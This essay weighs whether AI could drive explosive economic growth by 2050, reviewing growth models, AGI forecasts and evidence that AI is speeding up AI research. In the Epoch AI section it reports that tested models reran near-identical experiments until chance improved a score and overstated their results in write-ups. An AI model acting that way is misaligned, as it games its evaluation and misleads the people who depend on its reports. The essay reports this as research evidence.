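There is also a theoretical argument for the model, beyond its good fit. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. It then invests enough to double all four. Twice the labour, capital and skills doubles output, and twice the technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. With four times as much to invest, the economy can next triple every input, and output rises ninefold to 36. Robert Solow's standard growth model avoids this acceleration by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate whatever the economy does. Roodman argues that such models produce steady growth only because economists assume it.

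### A few jumps instead of a smooth curve

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, explains the same acceleration differently. He divides history into three modes, each with its own steady growth rate:

| Mode | Start of dominance | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 2 million BC | 224,000 years |
| Farming | about 4900 BC | 909 years |
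| Industry | AD 2020 | 6.3 years |
| Possible next mode | unknown | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |

Hanson dates the start of industry so late because he treats industrialisation as a slow transition that is still under way. Each mode grew more than a hundred times faster than the one before. Hanson gets the last row by assuming that the next jump will be about as large as earlier ones. If that jump began in 2041, by 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

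However, the pattern is based on two economic transitions plus an earlier period in which animal brains grew. In a later version of the paper, Hanson claims only that it "weakly suggests" another jump. The pattern is also a poor guide to timing. In the version of the model he prefers, two of the projected dates for the next growth mode had passed before he finished the paper, and the rest fall between 2067 and 2120. A doubling time of 6.3 years would mean growth of about 12% a year, and world growth has moved no closer to that rate since he wrote.

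Hanson's model fits his data much better than a hyperbola does, with an average error of 1.7% instead of 10%, but it has more adjustable parameters, which makes a close fit easier. His hyperbola reaches infinity in 2004, more than 40 years before Roodman's. Estimates of this date vary even more when they are based on shorter periods. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* estimates a date around 2100 from growth between AD 500 and 1000, but a date in the late 20th century from growth between 1300 and 1950.

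The data may be too weak to show whether growth accelerated continuously or in a few jumps. Ben Garfinkel, in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He concluded that a one-off transition around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as continuous acceleration. One commenter on his post agreed that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are very noisy, and that an error of a factor of 1.5 in the population estimate for AD 1 could remove the apparent acceleration, but added that growth clearly accelerated after 1500, when the data are better. Roodman, replying to Garfinkel, conceded that with data this bad, fancy mathematics may add little to a verbal argument.

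Whether past growth accelerated smoothly or in jumps affects a forecast of 2050 mainly through timing. A smooth curve implies a date, even if an unreliable one, while a history of jumps shows only that growth has sped up before. Karnofsky accepts in *A note on historical economic growth* that his case would be somewhat weaker if growth had come in jumps, but he would still expect a good chance of another acceleration this century.

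### Why 2% growth cannot last forever

Karnofsky also makes an argument that does not depend on ancient data. If the economy grew 2% a year for 8,200 years, it would become about 3 × 10<sup>70</sup> times its present size. Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10<sup>70</sup> atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time. Each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's. Economic value does not depend only on the quantity of material, so this may not be strictly impossible, but it would require a world changed far more than any forecast for 2050 describes. Growth must therefore eventually slow down, speed up until it hits a limit sooner, or collapse.

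The argument gives little reason to expect any of these by mid-century. If 2% growth were equally likely to end in any of the 8,200 years, the chance of its ending by 2050 would be about 0.3%. Some readers told Karnofsky, in effect, that they needn't be concerned for a few thousand years. In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, Karnofsky replies that he is thinking on a scale of billions of years, where a few thousand is very short. That is a good reason to regard the present growth rate as unusual, but it doesn't help predict when the rate will change.

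### The slowdown since 1960

Alexander argues that economic growth stopped accelerating around 1960 for the same reason that population growth did: extra output no longer produced many extra people, and the machines it paid for could not invent things.

This explanation also fits the steady growth in rich countries. If ideas get harder to find, the population has to grow just to keep economic growth constant, so Davidson isn't puzzled that growth hasn't risen since 1880. In the same models, growth accelerates again if extra output can buy extra researchers. Alexander argues that AI could restore this loop by doing the work that only people could do before. So does Tamay Besiroglu, who runs the AI company Mechanize and spoke at the Stanford seminar that Alma Mater reported on.

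If AI can do that, the last 10,000 years are a better guide to 2050 than the last 150. Roodman considers AI the most plausible cause of another explosion, but he derived his date of 2047 entirely from past output. Its closeness to some forecasts of AGI is therefore not evidence that those forecasts are right.

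## What AGI means and when it is expected

Whether growth speeds up again before 2050 depends largely on when AI can do work that only people could do before, above all research. Forecasters usually treat the arrival of AGI as that moment, but they define AGI differently, and their forecasts since 2023 range from 2027 to 2116. Executives at Nvidia and OpenAI have claimed that AGI already exists. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, called that claim premature in September 2026, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*.

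### What the definitions require

The easiest definitions to check are lists of tests. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a popular question on when the first "general AI" will appear. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, a system must pass a Turing test (judges cannot tell it from a person in conversation), show robotic skills, and score highly on a broad academic exam and a set of programming problems. A system could pass all these tests and still be unable to work independently for long enough to replace a human worker. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) add in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that forecasting platforms have to choose narrow, verifiable criteria, which probably makes their dates earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions.

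Other definitions are about work. OpenAI's charter refers to "most economically valuable work" but doesn't specify which work counts or how much of it is "most". On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander sets the bar at AI intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Definitions also differ in whom the AI has to match. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, Legg's "minimal AGI" can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. His "full AGI" covers the whole range of human thought, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies. Minimal AGI could take over a lot of office work, but the argument for much faster growth relies on AI that can replace good researchers, which is closer to full AGI.

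An AI lawyer that cost a thousand times as much as a human one would be remarkable, but it would not change how law firms work. Some surveys therefore also specify that the AI must be cheaper than human workers, or at least not much more expensive.

Many definitions leave out physical work. AI that met them could design a hospital, but people would still have to build it and nurse the patients unless robots had improved too. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, set a much higher standard in a January 2026 interview, transcribed in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026). He said that AGI must have all human cognitive abilities, including the ability to invent a theory like general relativity or a new genre of art. He would also include physical intelligence, such as that of elite athletes.

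Some forecasters define advanced AI by its effects. "Transformative AI" often means AI that changes society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, or that automates a large share of cognitive work. A forecast of when transformative AI will arrive is already a forecast of social change, so it can't also be evidence that the change will follow.

Forecast dates also depend on whether the forecast is about capability, diffusion or social change. Sarma and colleagues note that AI researchers mostly forecast when a capability will first exist, perhaps only inside the company that developed it, while economists forecast when it will measurably affect the economy. Someone who predicts AGI by 2030 and someone who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

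### The 2023 survey: 2047 or 2116

The best-known example of how much definitions matter is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, for which Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 about two milestones. The first, "high-level machine intelligence", arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The second, "full automation of labour", arrives when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. For both, respondents were to ignore work where being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

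| Milestone | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task | 2027 | 2047 |
| Machines can do every occupation | 2037 | 2116 |

The 69-year gap between high-level machine intelligence and full automation of labour is hard to justify. A surgeon's job consists of tasks, such as examining patients, operating, talking to families and coordinating all of this work. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do the surgeon's whole job, and every other job too. Full automation should therefore become feasible no later than high-level machine intelligence, or at most shortly afterwards.

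The gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so it isn't peculiar to one sample. Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but they point to two differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks included an assumption that science would continue without major disruption. And before the question about all occupations, respondents had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, then think of a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking of a specific job that is hard to automate may make full automation seem further away than reading an abstract phrase like "every task" does.

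Some respondents may also have thought about adoption, even though the question explicitly excluded it. Sarma and colleagues themselves describe the 2116 figure as requiring economic deployment.

The format of the question also affected the answers. Half the respondents named the year by which a milestone would reach a given probability, and the other half gave the probability of reaching it by a given year. For high-level machine intelligence, the 50% date was 17 years away (about 2040) with the first format and 34 years away (about 2057) with the second. The published date of 2047 combines the two.

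These forecasts are now mainly of historical interest. The respondents answered before AI agents could do a day's work on a software project, and opinion was already changing quickly. The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence barely changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, but it moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. The wording effects are still relevant, however, because they were not specific to the AI of 2023.

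### LEAP's forecast: 40% by 2050

A more recent survey used a much more precise definition. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a group of AI experts, economists, superforecasters and others whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked them about a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile (by 2025 standards) on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
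- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert said 80%. They then estimated when this would happen if it did happen, and the median answer was 2050. It is easy to read this as a 50% chance of AGI by 2050, but the date is a conditional forecast, meaning that it assumes AGI does arrive before 2100. The overall probability is lower:

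chance of AGI by 2050 = 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

The same calculation works for the other dates the experts gave:

| Year | Chance by then, if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, since 0.80 × 0.625 = 0.50. Because 62.5% is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, the experts' answers imply a 50% chance of AGI by around 2057. This date is approximate because it comes from multiplying the median answers to two separate questions, and someone who doubts that AGI will arrive this century may also expect it to arrive late if it does.

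Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047 if it happens, which implies a 40% chance by 2047. However, Todd (2026) found that superforecasters had underestimated the previous 18 months of AI progress more than AI experts had (*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

A 40% chance of AGI by 2050 does not mean a 60% chance that AI will have changed little. The first condition applies to every non-physical occupation, so AI could do most office work and still not meet it because of a few specialised jobs. More than half the panel would also have to agree that AI had succeeded, and the dispute between Legg and the executives suggests agreement could come late. On the other hand, AI could meet both conditions at a price few employers would pay. But if AI prices keep falling steeply, a fivefold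 difference in cost would not protect jobs for long.

### Forecasts from late 2026

Several well-known forecasters now give much earlier dates. Hassabis's date comes from an interview reported in Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), and Legg's comes from CNA's September report. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave his date to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who summarises their conversation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026).

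| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Legg, September | Minimal AGI: the cognitive tasks most people typically do | 50% by 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | AI better than top experts at virtually everything, able to automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis, October | AGI, which he has defined as all human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| Metaculus, July | "General AI": a set of tests, including robotics | Median of November 2030 |
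| Erdil, November | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| LEAP experts, April–May | AI that meets LEAP's two conditions | About 40% by 2050 |

Legg's forecast is for the least demanding kind of human-level AI in the table. He had given the same figure in December 2025, and said in September that he was still comfortable with it. He expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, so if minimal AGI arrived in 2028, full AGI would follow between 2031 and 2034.

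Hassabis has changed his forecast more. In January 2026 he expected AGI in five to ten years, a few months later he said "2030 plus or minus a year", and by October he expected it in two to three years. It is unclear whether he still means the very strict standard he used in January, especially the part about elite athletes. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI forecasts, agrees with that standard and thinks AI will not meet it this decade. Hassabis has acknowledged that some of his urgent language is meant to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously, which is a reason not to read his dates as calibrated probabilities.

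Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody substantially and deliberately slows AI down. They also forecast an earlier milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher", which is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human team working without AI. All of them think it will probably arrive in 2027. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They changed their forecasts mainly because the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI's contribution. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, considers a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat less likely than not.

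Forecasts have moved both earlier and later. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks forecasts by researchers whose definitions are close to AI doing most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. Most of them moved their dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025. Several moved them later during 2025, but everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. These dates are sensitive to a few months of news, so they could easily change again in 2027.

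Different definitions of AGI explain only part of the disagreement about when it will arrive. Sarma and colleagues point out that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing.

### What a median date hides

A forecaster's median date is the date by which they think an event is as likely as not to have happened. It doesn't show how the probability is spread on either side of that date. Erdil's median is 2040, for example, but he also gives a chance of up to about 20% that AI will rapidly improve itself and surpass every human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts that chance at more than 50%. According to Patel, the two agreed that this was not a huge difference and that either probability was high enough to require a serious plan.

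The spread is usually wider on the late side, because AGI can't arrive in the past but could arrive very late or never. In LEAP's conditional forecast, the experts' 25% date is 11 years before the median and their 75% date is 15 years after it. The experts also gave a 20% chance that AGI won't arrive before 2100.

The median answer can also hide disagreement within a group. In a 2025 LEAP survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, a quarter of the experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) by 2040, while another quarter gave 30% or less. Surveying more people doesn't remove this disagreement. The 2023 survey estimated the average forecast more precisely than the 2022 one, but only because more people took part, and individual answers still varied widely.

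For a forecast of 2050, the spread of possible AGI dates can matter more than the median date. If AGI arrived in 2050, it would have no time to affect the world of 2050. But the LEAP experts' answers imply a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, which would leave at least 11 years for its effects to build up. As an illustration, suppose output in 2050 will be ten times today's if AGI arrives by 2039, and 1.6 times today's otherwise. The median forecast is then 1.6 times today's output, but the average is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1.6, or about 3.3 times. Two people who agree on every probability could therefore give very different forecasts if one reports the median and the other the average.

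## How AI could make growth accelerate

The case for explosive growth is that AI could restart the historical loop between output, population and ideas, with machines in place of the extra people. It has four premises:

1. AI and robots become able to do nearly every task that people do.
2. Investment can multiply them, which it cannot do with human workers.
3. Higher output pays for more AI systems and robots, which raise output further.
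4. Some of them do research, so technology improves faster as well.

A firm that wants another engineer has to hire from the existing supply, and a country that wants a larger workforce has to admit immigrants or wait about twenty years for children to grow up. Adding an AI worker takes chips, electricity and a copy of the software, plus a robot if the work is physical.

In *Taking AGI Literally*, the economist Tom Cunningham defines AGI as AI that can do every task any human can do, including physical tasks through a robot. He supposes that the United States has 100 million such AI workers, about one for each leading AI chip likely to exist worldwide in 2030, and that their number doubles every year. The effective workforce would soon double every year too. If labour earns two thirds of income, a standard growth model multiplies output by 2<sup>2/3</sup>, or about 1.59, each time the workforce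 doubles. Output would then grow 59% a year, even without extra machines for the new workers to use. (Cunningham's draft gives growth of a third a year, which is lower than his assumptions imply.) The result depends heavily on the assumption that one chip can do one person's work.

### The two equations

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, set out the argument with one equation for production and another for ideas. The production equation is:

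*Y* = *A* × *K*<sup>*β*</sup>

*Y* is output and *A* is the level of technology, measured as TFP. *K* is the stock of everything that investment can buy, such as machines, buildings and computers. If *K* rises by 1%, output rises by about *β*%.

The equation for ideas is:

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *I*<sup>*λ*</sup> ÷ *A*<sup>*φ*</sup>

*I* is investment in research and *c* is a constant. The exponent *λ* measures how much progress speeds up with extra research, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent *φ* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

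Growth keeps speeding up if:

*λ*/*φ* + *β* > 1

The ratio *λ*/*φ* measures how much research improves technology in the long run. Erdil and Besiroglu put it at about 0.32 for the US economy, using the estimates by Bloom and colleagues of how fast ideas are getting harder to find. Permanently doubling research would therefore eventually improve technology by about 25%.

As long as people do most of the work, *β* is only about 0.3, because investment can buy more machines but not more people. The sum is then 0.62, so doubling all investment would raise output by only 54%. That is too little to pay for another doubling, so growth would fade unless the population kept growing.

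If AI can replace people, *K* also includes the workers. A second copy of every factory, with AI staff, should produce as much as the first, so *β* would be about 1 and the sum 1.32. Doubling all investment would then multiply output by 2.5, so the next round of investment could be larger still. Growth would accelerate with any *β* above 0.68, so a moderate shortage of things like land and minerals would not prevent it.

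Erdil and Besiroglu consider this kind of model fairly reliable because it also fits the long-run history of growth, including the recent slowdown. But some economists think institutions such as property rights and courts matter more for growth than the number of people having ideas. If they are right, multiplying the workforce might raise growth much less.

### An example with and without human labour as the limit

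Imagine an economy with 100 workers and 100 machines that produces 100 units of output a year, according to this formula:

output = technology × machines<sup>0.3</sup> × workers<sup>0.7</sup>

Technology starts at 1. The economy invests a fifth of its output every year, a machine costs one unit of output, and nothing wears out. If only people can work, all the investment goes into machines. If AI can replace people, the economy buys equal numbers of machines and AI workers, which also cost one unit each. In the last row of the table, AI workers also do research, which improves technology by 25% every time the workforce doubles.

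| | Growth in year 1 | Output after 10 years (start = 1) | Output after 24 years | Growth in year 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only people can work | 5.6% | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1.4% |
| AI workers, no new ideas | 10% | 2.6 | 9.8 | 10% |
| AI workers who also do research | 13% | 4.3 | about 130 | 41% |

With only human workers, each new machine adds less output than the one before, because the same 100 people have to operate all of them. By year 24 there are eight machines per person. AI workers remove that limit, so growth stays at 10% even without new inventions. Growth accelerates only when AI workers also do research, and it then passes 30% in year 20. The last row somewhat overstates growth, because technology in the example improves as soon as the workforce grows, whereas real research takes time.

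The 10% comes from invented prices. To see how fast a real economy could grow without any new ideas, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated what an AI worker would cost. They assumed that AI software could match the efficiency of the human brain, which performs very roughly 10<sup>15</sup> calculations per second. At 2023 prices, hardware with that capacity cost about $15,000. In their model, growth exceeds 30% a year if:

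cost of an AI worker ≤ *s*<sup>10/7</sup> × $150,000

Here *s* is the share of output that the economy invests. At a cost of $15,000, *s* has to be at least 20%, a normal rate for a Western country. They found that delays of a few years between investing and getting the new workers reduce growth only slightly.

Growth in the model depends heavily on the cost of an AI worker. With the same 20% investment rate, the model implies growth of about 13% a year at $50,000 per worker and about 6% at $150,000. The $15,000 covers only computing, so a worker with a robot body would cost more. The estimate of the brain's computing power could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. On the other hand, the calculation holds hardware prices at their 2023 level, and they have tended to fall.

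Erdil and Besiroglu also describe how explosive growth could happen without feedback. If AI took over a large share of work within a few years, output would jump to a much higher level. A tenfold increase over ten years, for example, means average growth of 26% a year, even if growth returns to normal afterward.

### Three feedback loops

The equations treat investment as a single quantity, but AI could accelerate its own development in at least three ways, which would work at very different speeds.

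The fastest feedback loop is through software. It doesn't require *K* to grow, because better software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, which then improve the software again. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) explains that older technologies had feedback loops too, but people still did most of the work in each round. As AI takes over more of the research, each improvement speeds up a larger share of the work on the next one. New software takes hours or weeks to deploy, so the whole process could in principle run within months.

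But the software loop also has the hardest condition to meet. If the chips stay the same, research effort grows only as fast as the software improves, and *β* drops out of the condition. Progress then accelerates only if *λ*/*φ* is above 1 for AI software, meaning that doubling the research effort eventually makes the software more than twice as good. The figure for the whole economy is 0.32. AI software is a young field and may well have better returns, but research also needs computing power for experiments and data for training, which better software does not automatically supply. Ramez Naam calculates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger than current data suggest just to sustain itself. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) reports that in a 2026 model by Tom Davidson, automating AI research also leads to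 explosive growth only under demanding conditions.

AI can also help make more and better chips. It could greatly shorten the design work, but a new chip factory takes years to build and equip. If AI did all the work of making computers, it could in effect reproduce itself. *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023) found no research estimating when this might happen.

In the third loop, robots build factories, power stations and more robots. Davidson and Rose Hadshar call the result an "industrial explosion". Its speed depends on how long the robots and factories take to build a full copy of themselves, including the mines and power supply. If this takes five years, industrial output grows about 15% a year, and if it takes two years, about 41%. The loop would probably start slowly, because the world has few capable robots and people would have to build the first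 factories.

Forecasts of explosive GDP growth usually depend on robots, because a software explosion could produce AI far better than any human scientist while most of the economy still ran on existing buildings and machines. But if that happened around 2030, slower feedback loops, such as robots building more robots, would still have twenty years to take effect before 2050.

### What the main models find

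Davidson's 2021 report on explosive growth reviewed many growth models. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, he tentatively put the chance of explosive growth this century at 30% if sufficiently advanced AI is developed. *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* says he gave a chance of more than 30% that human-level AI would arrive early enough for growth to reach 30% by 2100. If both accounts are right, his overall probability of explosive growth was only about 10%.

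Erdil and Besiroglu are more confident, putting the odds at about even that widespread automation and then explosive growth will both happen by 2100. Their odds of explosive growth given such automation must be higher still. They and Davidson rely on much the same economic theory, so they differ mostly in how likely they think advanced AI is and how much weight they give to objections. Erdil and Besiroglu also warn against high confidence, because they are applying growth models to conditions that nobody has observed.

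In Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's 2024 model, as Cunningham summarises it, the date of full automation is an assumption. Tasks differ in how much computation they need, and AI can do every task below a threshold that rises exponentially. In the main AGI scenario, AI can do every task within 20 years. Growth then rises to about 18% a year and wages fall by about 85%, because an employer would pay a person no more than the equivalent machine costs. In a faster scenario, full automation takes five years and output then doubles every four years. This is growth of about 19% a year, so the two scenarios differ much more in when the boom starts than in how fast output grows. In a business-as-usual scenario, there is no upper limit on the computation a task can need, so people always have something left to do.

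*GATE* (2025), a model from the research group Epoch AI, calculates the pace of automation instead of assuming it. Investment buys chips and pays for research on hardware and software, which together increase the computing power available for AI. More computing power lets AI do more tasks and do each more productively, and part of the extra output goes back into AI. Cunningham reports that world growth reaches 30% a year by 2035 on the model's default settings. Growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks.

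These results assume that an imaginary planner invests whatever amount is best for consumers in the long run. For 2025, that amount was about $25 trillion, roughly a fifth of world output and many times actual spending. GATE also leaves out shortages of training data, which probably makes its predicted growth too fast, and productivity gains unrelated to AI, which makes it too slow. Erdil, its lead author, said he did not expect US growth to average 30% over the following ten years. He thought such growth would take longer to arrive and that the model might be wrong.

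Other models give lower figures because people keep doing part of the work. Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Korinek considered AI that makes office and professional workers 30% more productive. Since those workers produce about 60% of all value, output would be 18% higher after ten years. If they also innovated faster, raising annual growth by one percentage point, output would nearly double in 20 years, compared with a gain of about a third without AI. Wiseman, in a 2025 paper that Cunningham cites, modeled AI taking over tasks gradually and found that growth would be 3 to 9 percentage points higher for 20 years. That would be the fastest growth the United States has ever sustained, but still far below 30%.

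### A century of ideas in a decade

Amodei's prediction for biology and MacAskill and Moorhouse's century of progress in a decade both imply progress at roughly ten times the normal pace. The equation for ideas can give a rough estimate of how much research this would take.

Suppose technology normally improves by 1% a year. After a century it is about 2.7 times as good, and ideas are much harder to find. With *λ*/*φ* at 0.32, keeping up the old pace would then take about 23 times as much research effort. Making technology improve ten times faster would multiply the effort needed by another 10 if researchers never duplicate work (*λ* = 1), or by about 27 if they duplicate a moderate amount (*λ* = 0.7). In total, research effort would have to grow about 230-fold or 600-fold. The higher figure matches MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate.

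No human workforce could grow that much in ten years, but an AI workforce that doubled every year would grow about 1,000-fold in that time. So the claim is at least consistent with what economists know about research, if AI can do all of the research and slow experiments and clinical trials don't delay it.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The software loop is the only one of the three that outsiders can already test in some detail. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed is based on 11 weeks of examining the company's internal data in late 2026 and interviews with about 15 employees. The estimate covers well-specified tasks and compares the recent pace with that of March 2024 to October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) report a 1.9-fold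 speed-up on the company's own index of benchmark scores, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. On those figures, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. This surprised many people who follow the field closely. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

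The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The index covers tasks with answers that are easy to check, where AI tends to improve fastest. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

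In informal polls, employees who used the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. If the figure were even roughly right, though, something other than researchers' working speed, such as computing power for experiments, would have to be holding progress back, since it had only doubled. METR found no major bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

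A doubling could be the start of a self-sustaining loop or a one-off gain from better tools. After a one-off gain, the pace of progress would level off or fall as ideas got harder to find. In a self-sustaining loop, the pace would keep rising even if the supply of chips and researchers stayed the same. One year of data from a company whose computing power was also growing isn't enough to tell which is happening.

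So far, most of the speed-up comes from AI helping researchers. METR concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to a reply by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October 2026, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents were good at monitoring training runs (79%) but much worse at writing code for the systems that run finished models (25%). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that such figures from real work show much slower progress than benchmarks and well-known forecasts do.

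Epoch AI tested whether AI could do a whole research project without help (Owen and Bye 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours on graphics processors and asked them to invent a new training technique. They compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Claude Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance.

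Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups overstated the results. A person would therefore have to check everything, which would cancel some of the time saved. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, did not match the human paper's result, even though they had probably seen the paper in training. Evidently, carrying out a research idea was hard for them, as well as coming up with one. This was a single task, and Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have. But *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a similar outcome in two other cases, where agents worked on research questions from unpublished papers and the papers' authors rejected both results.

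The findings at Anthropic and Epoch AI are compatible because AI can double the pace of a research team whose members choose the problems and check the results, and still be poor at running a project alone. For the explosive growth argument, this means AI already adds to research effort, but people still limit how far that effort can grow.

Forecasters disagree about how much AI progress would speed up if AI could do the research itself. Soon after the release of GPT-5 in 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how likely AI progress was to accelerate threefold, defined as six years' worth of past progress within some two-year period before 2029. The experts' median probability was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. The two groups were closer, at 20.5% and 18%, when asked to assume that AI outperformed people at month-long, open-ended research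 projects. The experts thought a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some of the superforecasters remained much more sceptical even then.

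## Bottlenecks that could keep growth modest

The models of explosive growth mostly assume that AI can do nearly every task. If people still have to do some of the work, that work could become a bottleneck, a task or input that limits total output however much everything else improves. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, uses his own research as an example. He has about 100 million times as many transistors on his desk as people had in the 1970s, but he is not 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but an economist still has to decide which one to invert.

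### Baumol's cost disease

In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that industries with fast-growing productivity often shrink as a share of the economy. In farming, for example, tractors and fertiliser made food much cheaper, and people spent more of their money on things like health care and education rather than on ten times as much food. A nurse or teacher can't look after many more people than before, but hospitals and schools still have to pay enough to keep staff from leaving for other industries, so their prices rise, an effect known as Baumol's cost disease.

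A country's growth rate is roughly the average of its industries' growth rates, weighted by how much people spend on each. As spending moves from fast-improving industries to slow ones, overall growth slows. Aghion, Jones and Jones conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is essential but hard to improve.

### What free tasks are worth

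The size of this effect depends on how easily people can replace one thing with another, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. Suppose AI cuts the price of some tasks to a quarter of what it was, relative to everything else. If *σ* is 1, the economy uses four times as much of them relative to everything else, and their share of spending doesn't change. If *σ* is 0.5, it uses only twice as much, so their share of spending falls. If *σ* is 0, it uses these tasks and everything else in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

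The standard formula is:

output = [*s* × *x*<sup>(*σ*−1)/*σ*</sup> + (1 − *s*) × *y*<sup>(*σ*−1)/*σ*</sup>]<sup>*σ*/(*σ*−1)</sup>

Here *x* is the amount of work done on AI's tasks and *y* is the amount done on all other tasks. Both start at 1, and *s* is the share of spending that goes to AI's tasks at the start. When *σ* is 0.5, the formula becomes much simpler:

output = 1 ÷ [*s*/*x* + (1 − *s*)/*y*]

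Suppose AI's tasks make up half of all spending, and the amount of other work stays the same:

| Work done on AI's tasks | Total output | AI's tasks as a share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 9% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1% |
| Unlimited | 2 | 0% |

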